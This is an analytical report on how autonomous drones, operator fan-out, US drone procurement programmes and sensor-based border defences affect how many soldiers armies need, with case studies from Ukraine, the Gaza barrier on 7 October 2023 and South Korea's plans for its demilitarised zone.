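Weapons that choose their own targets are older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area until it or its operator picks a target, then dives on it. The Harpy looks for radar signals and attacks their source. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the American definition. The Harpy's task is unusually easy, because an air defence radar reveals its position by transmitting and few harmless objects send out the same signal.

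The Harop, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, added a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and call off the attack. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020. The Harop involves people more closely than the earlier weapon because it can attack a much wider range of targets, and recognising those takes judgement.

Russia's best-known loitering munition, the Lancet, also sends video to an operator, and a separate reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War says that Russian operators generally still have to determine the target, but that the drones are getting better at pursuing it afterwards.

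Some Shahed-type drones have become less autonomous in one respect. Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, according to Kasapoğlu. A basic Shahed needs no pilot after launch, but Russia has fitted some with cameras and modems, and these need operators, who can adjust the route and dodge defences, as Euromaidan Press' *What Ukraine’s fifth year of war will really look like* (2026) explains.

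The V2U drone is the strongest Russian candidate for full autonomy. Just Security reports that Russia deployed it in February 2025 and that it can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator. Ukrainian intelligence published its technical details, which include a Chinese minicomputer and an Nvidia processor powerful enough to recognise targets. The parts can't show how often the drone has picked a target by itself.

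Evidence about the Turkish Kargu-2 is weaker. A 2021 United Nations report described its use against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the weapon's precision strikes. A missing data link doesn't prove the weapon acted autonomously, because an operator could have selected the target before the link was lost.

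A test in Ukraine is the clearest reported case of drones killing people whom no operator had selected. In 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones' Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed the test to New Scientist. The setting was called "Terminator mode", according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The test was a one-off, and drones told to attack everything in an area do not have to tell enemies from everyone else, which is the hardest problem.

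Some manufacturers advertise more autonomy than soldiers use. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as working in teams under one person, who supervises them and can intervene. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet". That describes everyday fighting in Ukraine well, but the Harpy and the 2024 test show that it is too strong as a general claim. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, callsign Walrus, said that both sides had the capability but didn't use it widely. He expected its use to grow over the following 18 months.

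### How terminal guidance works

The kind of autonomy that has spread fastest controls only the last part of the flight. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes the add-on that provides it as a module that sometimes consists of just a camera and a chip. The pilot flies to the area as usual and marks a target on the screen, or accepts one the software has marked. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it.

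Guidance helps because the radio link often fails just before impact. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal, and the drone is closest to any jammers near the target. The pilot then loses the video feed and usually the drone, unless guidance has already taken over.

Breaking Defense (2025) wrote that drones with this guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as ordinary ones. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, puts the autonomous hit rate of attack drones from companies linked to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, at more than 70 percent. If both figures are right, ordinary drones hit about one time in five, which is close to earlier estimates for FPV drones. However, a hit rate that counts only drones that locked on to a target would be higher than one that counts every launch. Pilots may also choose the easiest targets for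 the software.

If the figures are right, an army needs about 1.4 guided drones for each hit, compared with five ordinary ones. But each flight still takes the same crew. If a flight lasts 20 minutes and software handles the last 30 seconds, the pilot flies the other 97.5 percent, so a commander who wants ten drones in the air still needs ten pilots.

Pilots benefit indirectly because each hit takes fewer flights. An army with a fixed list of targets could manage with fewer crews, but Ukraine has no shortage of targets and is more likely to use the time saved to hit more of them. Guidance may also reduce the skill a pilot needs, which would make recruits easier to find.

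### From a few thousand drones to tens of thousands

Guided drones were rare in Ukraine before a planned expansion in 2025. Breaking Defense put the number at about 10,000, or 0.5 percent of the country's drone purchases. Ukraine has since used that many of a single model in three months, which works out at about 110 a day. The three-month figure comes from a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

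The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and uses cameras and AI to detect, track and attack targets. Perennial Autonomy, a company Schmidt owns, makes the drone, and Ukrainian units have used it since spring 2025, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Drones of this class hunt supply trucks far behind the front. An interviewee from the 1st Azov Corps called this work "a daily process" in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*.

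A person may still approve each target that the 10,000 Hornets attack. Perennial Autonomy also makes the Bumblebee, an FPV drone, and had sent tens of thousands of them to Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces by April 2026. A source close to the company told Janes that the Bumblebee's software identifies possible targets, that the operator chooses among them, and that the company doesn't support fully autonomous target selection. If the company applies the same policy to the Hornet, a person approves each of its targets too.

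### How many drones can one person control?

Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed a simple way to estimate fan-out in the early 2000s:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. A drone that needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone has a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10. The added 1 is the drone the operator is attending to while the other nine run unattended. A drone that needs constant piloting has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is one. For the 20-minute flight with 30 seconds of terminal guidance, the fan-out is 0.5/19.5 + 1, or 1.03.

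The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the drones take turns. Ten drones that each need attention one minute in ten would take up all of the operator's time, leaving no slack for when two need help at once. In a standard queueing model, where the time a drone runs unattended and the time it needs attention both vary randomly around their averages, each of the ten drones waits an average of about two minutes whenever it needs attention. With five drones, the average wait falls to about half a minute.

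Mary Cummings and colleagues at MIT later added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A two-minute wait cuts the fan-out from ten to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. A bomber hovering in a quiet area can wait, but an FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in two minutes.

Drones wait longest for an operator during attacks, because commanders often want them all to arrive together. If ten drones find targets at the same moment and one operator spends 20 seconds on each, the last drone waits three minutes, and a truck may have driven off by then.

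Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras of the US Army War College expect operators to deal with such backlogs by paying less attention. They describe people approving recommendations in batches or accepting them without checking. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, who spent 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Although he was formally in the loop, the software was making most of the decision. A high fan-out may therefore come partly from worse checking, and a count of operators won't show whether it does.

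Letting each pilot control even a few drones would still reduce the number of people needed. Five basic FPV crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and an explosives engineer, have 15 members. If one pilot and one navigator could handle all five drones, and each drone kept its own engineer, the total would fall to seven. Walrus sees this as a significant advantage for an army as short of soldiers as Ukraine's.

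### Swarms in combat

Many drones can attack together without being a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. President Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. That is a fan-out of one drone per operator. Just Security reports that the drones could keep flying and hit their targets after losing contact, but operators selected the targets on their screens.

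In a true swarm, the drones divide some of the work among themselves. The best-documented combat example uses software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used it more than a hundred times. A typical mission involved one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs. People set the target area and authorised the attack, while the drones worked out when to strike and which would go first.

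Three people ran such a mission: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. It would have taken nine without the software, so the crew was two thirds smaller, not counting the people who armed and repaired the drones. The unit had used up to eight drones at once, and Swarmer had tested 25. The software replaced people on these missions, but a typical one still had one person for each drone.

Documented swarms in combat remain small. The 2024 test used a larger group of ten quadcopters, but flying ten drones at once doesn't prove that they coordinated. Anduril's description of teams under "a single human operator" is a sales claim about what its system can do.

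### What holds autonomy back

Much of what limits these weapons' autonomy is technical. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. A distant vehicle may cover only a few pixels, and better cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive. More computing power adds weight and drains the battery. Commanders don't want to put costly parts into a drone that is destroyed when it strikes its target.

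Recognition software can also fail when targets or their surroundings change in appearance. Snow may confuse a model trained on few images of it, and after Spiderweb the Russians put tyres and new paint on their aircraft to make them harder to recognise. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems develops recognition software, says the company's software identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and a program's certainty about an answer is not the same as how often it is right.

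Searching for a target is much harder for software than following one that a pilot has marked. If the software examines 1,000 harmless objects for every real target and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it will raise ten false alarms for each real target, even if it finds every target. A person can dismiss most of these false alarms quickly, but a drone without an operator would attack the flagged objects, possibly hitting its own side.

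Target recognition is improving. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, published praise for software that marks targets a kilometre away, even when the pilot can't see them. A month earlier, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that the technology still couldn't fully replace the operator.

Other limits are policy choices. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the US government has deliberately left vague. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships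 against incoming drones and missiles.

These rules could change quickly, because in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The directive doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia. The United Nations wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments still disagree about what the term covers. Companies also set their own limits, as Perennial Autonomy does with the Bumblebee. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in February over the use of its AI model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

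For now, legal limits on autonomy probably add little to the number of people armies need. American rules allow the most autonomy in defending against drones and missiles, which are also among the easiest targets for software to recognise. The rules are stricter about attacks on people, where software is more likely to make mistakes and a commander would often want a human check anyway. If recognition becomes reliable enough for one person to send out dozens of drones, the requirement to approve each target will start to limit how many that person can use.

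## Have programmes to field autonomous weapons in mass delivered?

Ukraine and Russia built their drone forces during a war. The United States has tried to build its own through procurement programmes, mainly to offset China's larger forces. The first programme fell far short of its target. Later ones have ordered many more machines, but deliveries are late, and most of the money requested for 2027 depends on a bill that Congress may not pass.

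### Replicator

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. The Pentagon was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems, in the air, at sea and elsewhere, by August 2025. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the aim was to spread American firepower over many inexpensive machines, so that an enemy would have to spend more on shooting them down than they cost.

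The number delivered is secret. The Congressional Research Service cites one former defence official who said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the summer of 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reached the same conclusion after interviewing a dozen people, though it relied partly on the same official. The evidence for an exact figure is thin, but the programme's defenders in the article credit it with other achievements and do not claim that it met the target.

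Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* reports that the chosen drones had persistent technical faults, worked badly with existing command systems, cost too much and took too long to build. Some were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon hired seven companies to work on software for autonomy and control, but never obtained a program that could command large swarms of different drones. This failure matters most for manpower, because without such software each type of drone needs its own controls and trained operators.

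*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insider history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, puts more weight on money. It says that Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Even so, the first drones reached troops in May 2024, about five months after Hicks approved the purchase. One former official said that Replicator became a low priority after the administration changed in January 2025. That change and the late budgets can explain some of the delay after May 2024, but not why the Pentagon chose drones that weren't ready.

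Replicator's defenders say its larger purpose was to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology faster. Doug Beck, who ran the programme as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, sees Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's later procurement reforms as a continuation of that work. Hegseth's Pentagon did keep the basic idea and ask for far more money for it. But the war in Ukraine gave any administration a strong reason to buy drones, so it's hard to tell how much of this was due to Replicator.

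### A request for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator in 2025. Its director, Steven Marks, told senators that its job was to bring together what commanders need, what engineers can design and what industry can build (Marks (2026), in *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). The group received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

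The comparison exaggerates the increase, because DAWG would have up to five years to spend nearly all of the money, as Task & Purpose reports. Spread evenly, the money comes to about $11 billion a year, or roughly 50 times the 2026 budget. Much of the money would also go to purchases and factories. DefenseScoop found that $39.2 billion of the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems is labelled "Drone Dominance", the name of a separate programme for small attack drones.

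Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular defence budget. The rest depends on reconciliation, a separate kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. In September 2026 Marks warned that DAWG would lose momentum if it didn't get "something". By then the bill looked increasingly likely to fail, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’*. Without the bill, the remaining $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of the plan.

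Congress has been more willing to fund drones than to rely on one-time reconciliation money for them. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, reports that three of the four main congressional defence committees had worked through the budget request by August. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more in ordinary annual funding than the administration requested, including money for drones and counter-drone technology. It also criticises the reliance on one-time money, noting that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 budget in the summer, Congress had passed neither the annual defence policy bill nor the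 defence spending bill.

### Drone Dominance

The Drone Dominance programme buys small one-way attack drones like those Ukrainian crews use. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 of them by 2027. It chooses suppliers through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. Many of the models are ordinary FPV drones flown remotely by a pilot, so the programme is at least as much about large numbers as about autonomy.

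In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that 30,000 drones were "being delivered now", according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). On 25 August, however, the Pentagon's own order tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440, or 60 percent, delivered, according to Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Only three of the 11 companies had delivered their full orders, although more than five months had passed and the deadline was four and a half. Drones delivered by three of the companies were still awaiting inspection.

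Roblin blames a shortage of parts. American law keeps Chinese components out of these drones, and suppliers elsewhere don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors and chips. The Pentagon expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. That may work over several years, but it's a poor way to get drones quickly.

The drones themselves have improved. Only 24 percent of drones flew 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 models tested at long range in the second reached 15 kilometres (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The two results aren't quite comparable, since the first counts individual drones and the second counts models. The second Gauntlet also followed a qualifying round with 79 systems from 49 companies (Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet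 II Gets Underway*, 2026), so many of the weaker systems had probably dropped out.

The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. With the first 30,000, that makes 90,000, less than half of the goal of 200,000. Two more main rounds are due about six months apart, which would put the last one in autumn 2027. If deliveries again take more than five months, some of the 200,000 won't arrive until 2028.

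In November 2026 the Pentagon said that it had delivered more than 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year, but about 95 percent of these were equipment for stopping other people's drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) lists over 24,000 counter-drone systems, about 1,300 one-way attack drones and about 100 unmanned vessels. Still, 1,300 attack drones in a year is probably more than Replicator delivered in two.

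### How far behind is the United States?

Roblin puts the combined output of Ukraine and Russia at "many millions" of small drones a year. Precise totals are harder to establish, but 10,000 guided drones made up 0.5 percent of Ukraine's purchases before the 2025 expansion, which implies that Ukraine was buying about 2 million drones a year. At that rate, the 13,440 drones delivered to the Pentagon by late August would equal two and a half days of Ukrainian purchases, and the full goal of 200,000 would equal about five weeks.

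Ukraine and Russia can build so many drones because they buy cheap parts from China. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their components. China's military plans are harder to measure than its industry, but in a long war it could probably build far more small drones than the United States, and it could stop selling parts to others.

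Counting drones makes less sense for a war over Taiwan, though. American commanders want to fill the Taiwan Strait with so many drones that a Chinese invasion fleet could hardly cross it. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a drone with a 15-kilometre range is of little use over most of it. Drones with enough range cost more and are harder to build in large numbers, which is one reason Replicator's target of a few thousand was more ambitious than it looks beside Ukraine's millions.

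### Did any of the plans cut posts?

None of these programmes seems to have included a plan to reduce the number of people in uniform. Officials said Replicator would supplement larger, more expensive weapons, not replace them, so the crews of existing ships and aircraft would stay. In January 2026, more than two years after Replicator's launch, the Congressional Research Service still listed the number of people needed to operate thousands of drones as an open issue for Congress.

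*Autonomous Warfare*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, promises to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". The aim is to put fewer soldiers in danger, not to employ fewer of them. Benjamin Jensen, a CSIS analyst, told Task & Purpose that a drone could defend a frontline position in place of a soldier and so let an army "spread your forces and cover more areas". This would move soldiers to other areas rather than cut the number an army needs.

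Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, made a better case for real savings in manpower when he testified to Congress about Replicator. He argued that machines can increasingly exchange information directly, so fewer people are needed to relay it, and that more operator involvement is likely to worsen performance in most missions. If he is right, the savings depend on software that makes different systems work together, which Replicator failed to get.

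The experience of Ukrainian crews gives a rough idea of how many operators the small drones would need without such software. Each drone flies only once, so the number of operators depends on how quickly an army uses the drones. An average Ukrainian strike crew makes about three hits a month and uses 2.5 to 5 drones per hit, or 90 to 180 drones a year. At that rate, using 200,000 drones in a year would take about 1,100 to 2,200 crews of three to five people each. That is 3,300 to 11,000 people, not counting reconnaissance teams, technicians and instructors. A fifth as many crews would be enough if they were as productive as those in Ukraine's specialised drone branch.

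A military with more than a million people could find that many in its existing ranks. The US Army already does this in a small way by having soldiers fly drones on top of their normal jobs. This adds no posts but takes time from other work. An officer who served with the 82nd Airborne Division in the Middle East argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the practice no longer produces good enough operators. He wants drone operation to be a dedicated job specialty, and thinks the Army's main problem is now finding skilled people rather than machines.

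His account also suggests that autonomy will change these jobs more than it removes them. One computer at a single launch site could take in video and other data from up to 20 sensors at once, and a brigade could have hundreds of these streams. Software does the first sorting, but people then have to check the most important detections, throw out false alarms and keep the network running. As an advocate of a new specialty, he has a reason to stress its difficulty, but his description fits the Air Force's experience with Reapers, where more video created more work for analysts.

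If each operator could supervise ten drones, 1,000 drones would need 100 operators per shift. That is possible, but it takes away much of the saving that autonomy is supposed to bring. Defense One therefore overstates the problem when it calls human oversight of thousands of drones at once "a mathematical impossibility".

Buying many different models increases the training needed. Marks visited a special forces exercise where troops were using six to eight systems that each required different skills, and he wants to standardise on one or two. Drone Dominance, by contrast, ordered from 11 companies in its first round alone. Competition keeps prices down and spreads the risk that a supplier fails, but instructors and technicians have to learn every model that reaches their units.

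The counter-drone systems in the Middle East need people too. Some may save labour compared with older air defences, but much of the work exists only because enemies now have cheap drones.

The Pentagon is also creating new headquarters and careers. In mid-2026 Hegseth put one manager in charge of most drone programmes. His memo left the staff of DAWG and the counter-drone task force where they were (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*, 2026) and ordered the new office to hire its own staff within 30 days (MeriTalk). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, due by 1 October 2027, and new drone specialties in every military department (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will add its own command beneath it (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss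 ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Many of the people in these organisations will probably come from existing units, so the military as a whole may not grow. But headquarters' share of the American army grew when it adopted trucks and tanks between the world wars, and the plans for 2027 suggest that drones could have a similar effect.

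## Can sensors and remote guns guard a border with few soldiers?

Guarding a fixed border looks easier to automate than attacking. The army knows the ground and can lay cables years in advance, and most of the work is watching an empty fence. Israel automated its border with Gaza and moved soldiers elsewhere. South Korea plans to cut the number of guards on its border with North Korea by almost three quarters.

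### The parts of an automated border

A wall or fence slows intruders. Ground sensors pick up footsteps or digging, radar detects movement, and cameras show what caused the alarm. The signals go to a control room, where a few soldiers watch many kilometres at once and can fire guns mounted on towers. When they see someone crossing, they send a reaction force.

Remote guns can keep intruders off a strip of ground, but they can't search a ditch, arrest anyone or retake a post. Soldiers have to do those things, so they must arrive before the intruders reach their target. Better sensors give earlier warning and a stronger fence delays the intruders longer, but neither helps without soldiers available to respond.

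The possible saving is large. On a 65-kilometre border, posting two sentries every 300 metres takes about 430 soldiers at any moment. Suppose instead that a fence delays intruders by 15 minutes, and that a squad of ten needs five minutes to set off and then drives at 40 kilometres an hour. Each squad can cover about 13 kilometres of border, so five squads, or 50 soldiers, can reach any intruders before they get past the fence. With another 20 people watching screens, the army needs 70 on duty, about a sixth as many.

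Sensors and remote guns can guard a border with few soldiers if intrusions come one at a time. A longer border needs more sentries, but the reaction force has to be large enough to cover every place the enemy attacks at once. If attackers use 59 routes, sending a squad of ten to each takes 590 soldiers, which is more than the number of sentries. Pairs of sentries couldn't stop a mass attack either, but an army that prepares for one loses the manpower saving unless it can quickly call in soldiers who normally do other work.

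Every alarm also takes someone's time. Israel's state comptroller warned in a report on the Lebanese border that the number of false alarms could make troops less ready for a real crossing, according to The Jerusalem Post.

### The Gaza barrier

In December 2021 Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza, which the Palestinian armed group Hamas controlled. The barrier was 65 kilometres long and had hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, according to *Israel completes ‘iron wall’ underground Gaza barrier* (2021). It included a fence more than six metres high, a wall below ground and a remote-controlled weapon on the coast. Israel Hayom (2021) put the cost at $1.1 billion.

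Most of the money was spent underground, because Hamas fighters had used tunnels to enter Israel during the 2014 war. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli channel N12, gives a total budget of 5 billion shekels, somewhat more than the announced cost. The fence above ground accounted for 122 million shekels of that, about 2.4 percent.

The remote guns predated the new barrier. *Remote-controlled killing* (Cook, 2010) described machine guns on watchtowers every few hundred metres. Young women soldiers aimed and fired them with a joystick from an operations room. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) shows how such a room worked at Nahal Oz, a base close to the fence. Each observer had three screens with five views each. When a Palestinian came too close to the fence, she marked the spot, which set off a siren and sent the location to commanders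 or to soldiers in the field. At 15 views per person, 300 cameras would need 20 observers on duty, or roughly 100 to staff the room around the clock.

After Israel finished the barrier, the army moved an infantry battalion away from the border, a senior officer told the New York Times in an investigation reprinted by The Irish Times (2023). By October 2023, three infantry battalions and a tank battalion remained, with about 1,500 soldiers. If the battalion that left was of average size, the barrier freed about 375 soldiers, a fifth of the original force. The barrier therefore cost almost $3 million per soldier freed, although Israel built it mainly to stop tunnels.

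### 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked early on a Saturday that was also a Jewish holiday, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 captive to Gaza. The Israeli army later investigated how its defences had collapsed, and journalists interviewed many survivors.

The rockets began at 6:29. Observers at Nahal Oz saw the first group approaching the fence at 6:31 and reported it immediately, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Two minutes later, another observer reported the first explosion at the fence, which gave way easily. A senior officer told N12 that the fence was only ever meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes.

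Hamas also attacked the equipment that let a small number of soldiers watch a large area. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* describes how its drones bombed communication towers, surveillance centres and remote guns, while snipers shot out cameras. Screens in the Nahal Oz control room went dark. The base's observation balloon, which gave a deeper view into Gaza, was already out of action, as were two others along the border. BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* reports that the repair was due on Sunday.

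Some of the guns still worked. At the Yiftach outpost, colleagues told an observer, Isabella Sanger, that all five remote guns were down. She tested the system anyway, found one camera working and killed attackers who had tried to escape in a stolen army vehicle (Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost*). But the guns were in fixed positions that Hamas had been able to study for years.

Only 671 soldiers were in the area when the attack began, about ten per kilometre of border, according to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. Middle East Eye reports 767. About half the usual force was away for the holiday. In the first half hour 1,175 attackers crossed, and by noon about 5,500 had entered. They made 114 openings in the fence over the day. The Gaza Division, which commanded the sector, declared its highest infiltration alert at 6:38 but assumed that about 70 people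 were crossing at four to eight places.

The reaction force was too small and arrived too late. At Nahal Oz, one sentry guarded the whole base, and the standby unit was an officer and three soldiers. Hamas overran the base shortly before 9:00 a.m. Around 11:00 a.m. the power went out, which released the electric locks on the control room. The first reinforcements arrived at 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the first warning. Fifty-three soldiers from the base died, including 16 observers.

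Ambushes and poor information delayed the troops more than distance did. Thousands of soldiers were less than 40 minutes from the towns under attack, The Irish Times reports, but Hamas had set up ambushes at road junctions. Commanders also didn't know where to send troops. The headquarters of the Gaza Division and both its brigades shared a single base, which was under attack. At 8:29 the army's central command post was receiving reports of only 55 percent of the incidents. An internal army report, quoted in Ynet's *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*, concluded that hundreds of available troops could have reached the border by 9:00 instead of 11:00.

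### Technology, troops or warnings?

Some Israelis blame the technology. Officials who worked on the barrier told N12 that many of the promised systems never materialised, and one officer said that its two patrol robots ran only when journalists visited. The defence ministry replied that the sensors had provided early warning and real-time information. The ministry has an interest in defending the project, but the Nahal Oz timeline shows that the observers reported the attack within two minutes. The ministry also says that the underground wall stopped new tunnels, and the attackers did come above ground. The technology failed mainly because it barely delayed the attackers and stopped working when they shot at it.

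In its inquiries, the army also blamed the shortage of troops. It had stationed fewer soldiers behind the fence because it trusted the fence too much, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. But the missing battalion alone probably wouldn't have stopped the attack. Its 375 soldiers would have brought the 671 to 1,046, still fewer than the first wave of attackers. If nobody had been on leave either, the army would have had almost 1,900, more than the first wave but only a third of the number who entered. More soldiers would probably have saved lives in particular places, but the army had no plan for an invasion on this scale, and only 91 of the 162 soldiers at Nahal Oz carried weapons.

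The third explanation is that commanders ignored warnings. Former observers told NBC Los Angeles that they had repeatedly reported suspicious activity and that nobody listened. The BBC found that soldiers in other units had noticed it too. In 2018, military intelligence had reportedly received a detailed Hamas plan for a mass attack above ground. The American institute IDA concludes that Israeli leaders rejected reports that contradicted their assumptions about Hamas and moved resources away from Gaza.

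Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that one of the army's central inquiries found instead that nobody, even at the lowest intelligence level, had detected any sign of the attack beforehand. That is hard to reconcile with the observers' accounts, or with the "at least 10 warning signs" over two years that Zitun also reports. The army was investigating itself, and its teams generally had orders not to recommend action against individuals. It hasn't published the full written reports (Ynet's *Inside IDF's secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures*). The observers' version deserves more weight because a finding of total surprise suits officers who missed the signs.

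Ignored warnings probably explain the most, because the belief that Hamas wouldn't attack also explains why the army kept so few troops on the border. A small border force can survive a mass attack only if reinforcements are already on their way or very close. Israeli reservists trained to have a battalion ready within 24 hours and relied on intelligence for that much notice. Misjudging Hamas would have mattered less with a large permanent garrison. When the army cut the garrison, the border's defence depended more on predicting Hamas's intentions, which cameras on the fence couldn't reveal.

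The army concluded that the fence needs surveillance, firepower and personnel, and does little good if any of the three is missing. It has since moved to arm its observers and place their bases a safe distance from the border, JNS reports. Israel still uses remote guns, including 23 mounted on cranes inside Gaza, according to *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026). But its next large barrier comes with more soldiers. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins* describes a system about 500 kilometres long, costing $1.7 billion, and a new army division to secure much of the same border region.

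### South Korea's plan for 6,000 guards

South Korea has guarded its side of the demilitarised zone, a strip four kilometres wide and about 250 kilometres long, since the Korean War ended in 1953. It began installing unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns there around 2010, according to StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026). The best-known Korean weapon of this kind is the SGR-A1, a stationary gun that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s. It detects people with cameras and can ask them for a password. The company said a soldier had to approve any shot, though other accounts describe an automatic mode.

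Even with those towers, the border needs 22,000 guards. In April 2026 the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, said that an AI-based surveillance system would let about 6,000 guard it (Financial News, 2026). Stars and Stripes gives 2040 as the target date.

The main reason for the plan is a shortage of young men. South Korea had about 450,000 active troops in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2019. Choi (2026) says the country's demographics make it necessary to replace human sentries with autonomous systems. Even if the plan works completely, it will free 16,000 people, which is less than 4 percent of the 2025 force and a small fraction of the decline since 2019.

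The 16,000 figure is a target, so nobody has measured a saving yet. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) reports that the ministry also wants to rely more on mobile response units and hire private companies to guard bases in the rear. Part of the saving may therefore be work shifted elsewhere, since some former guards could end up in the response units and contractors aren't counted as soldiers.

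The planned density is almost the same as Israel's around Gaza.

| Border | Soldiers | Soldiers per kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, nobody on leave, October 2023 | 1,500 | 23 |
| Gaza, morning of 7 October 2023 | 671 | 10 |
| Korea, 2026 | 22,000 | 88 |
| Korea, planned for 2040 | 6,000 | 24 |

South Korea would not necessarily suffer the same collapse, despite the resemblance. The Gaza figures include tank crews, while the Korean ones cover only guards. South Korea also has minefields, a much wider strip to watch and large army units stationed behind the border. Unlike Israel in 2023, it has spent decades preparing for an invasion. The guards' everyday job is to catch individuals and small groups, the task that suits sensors best.

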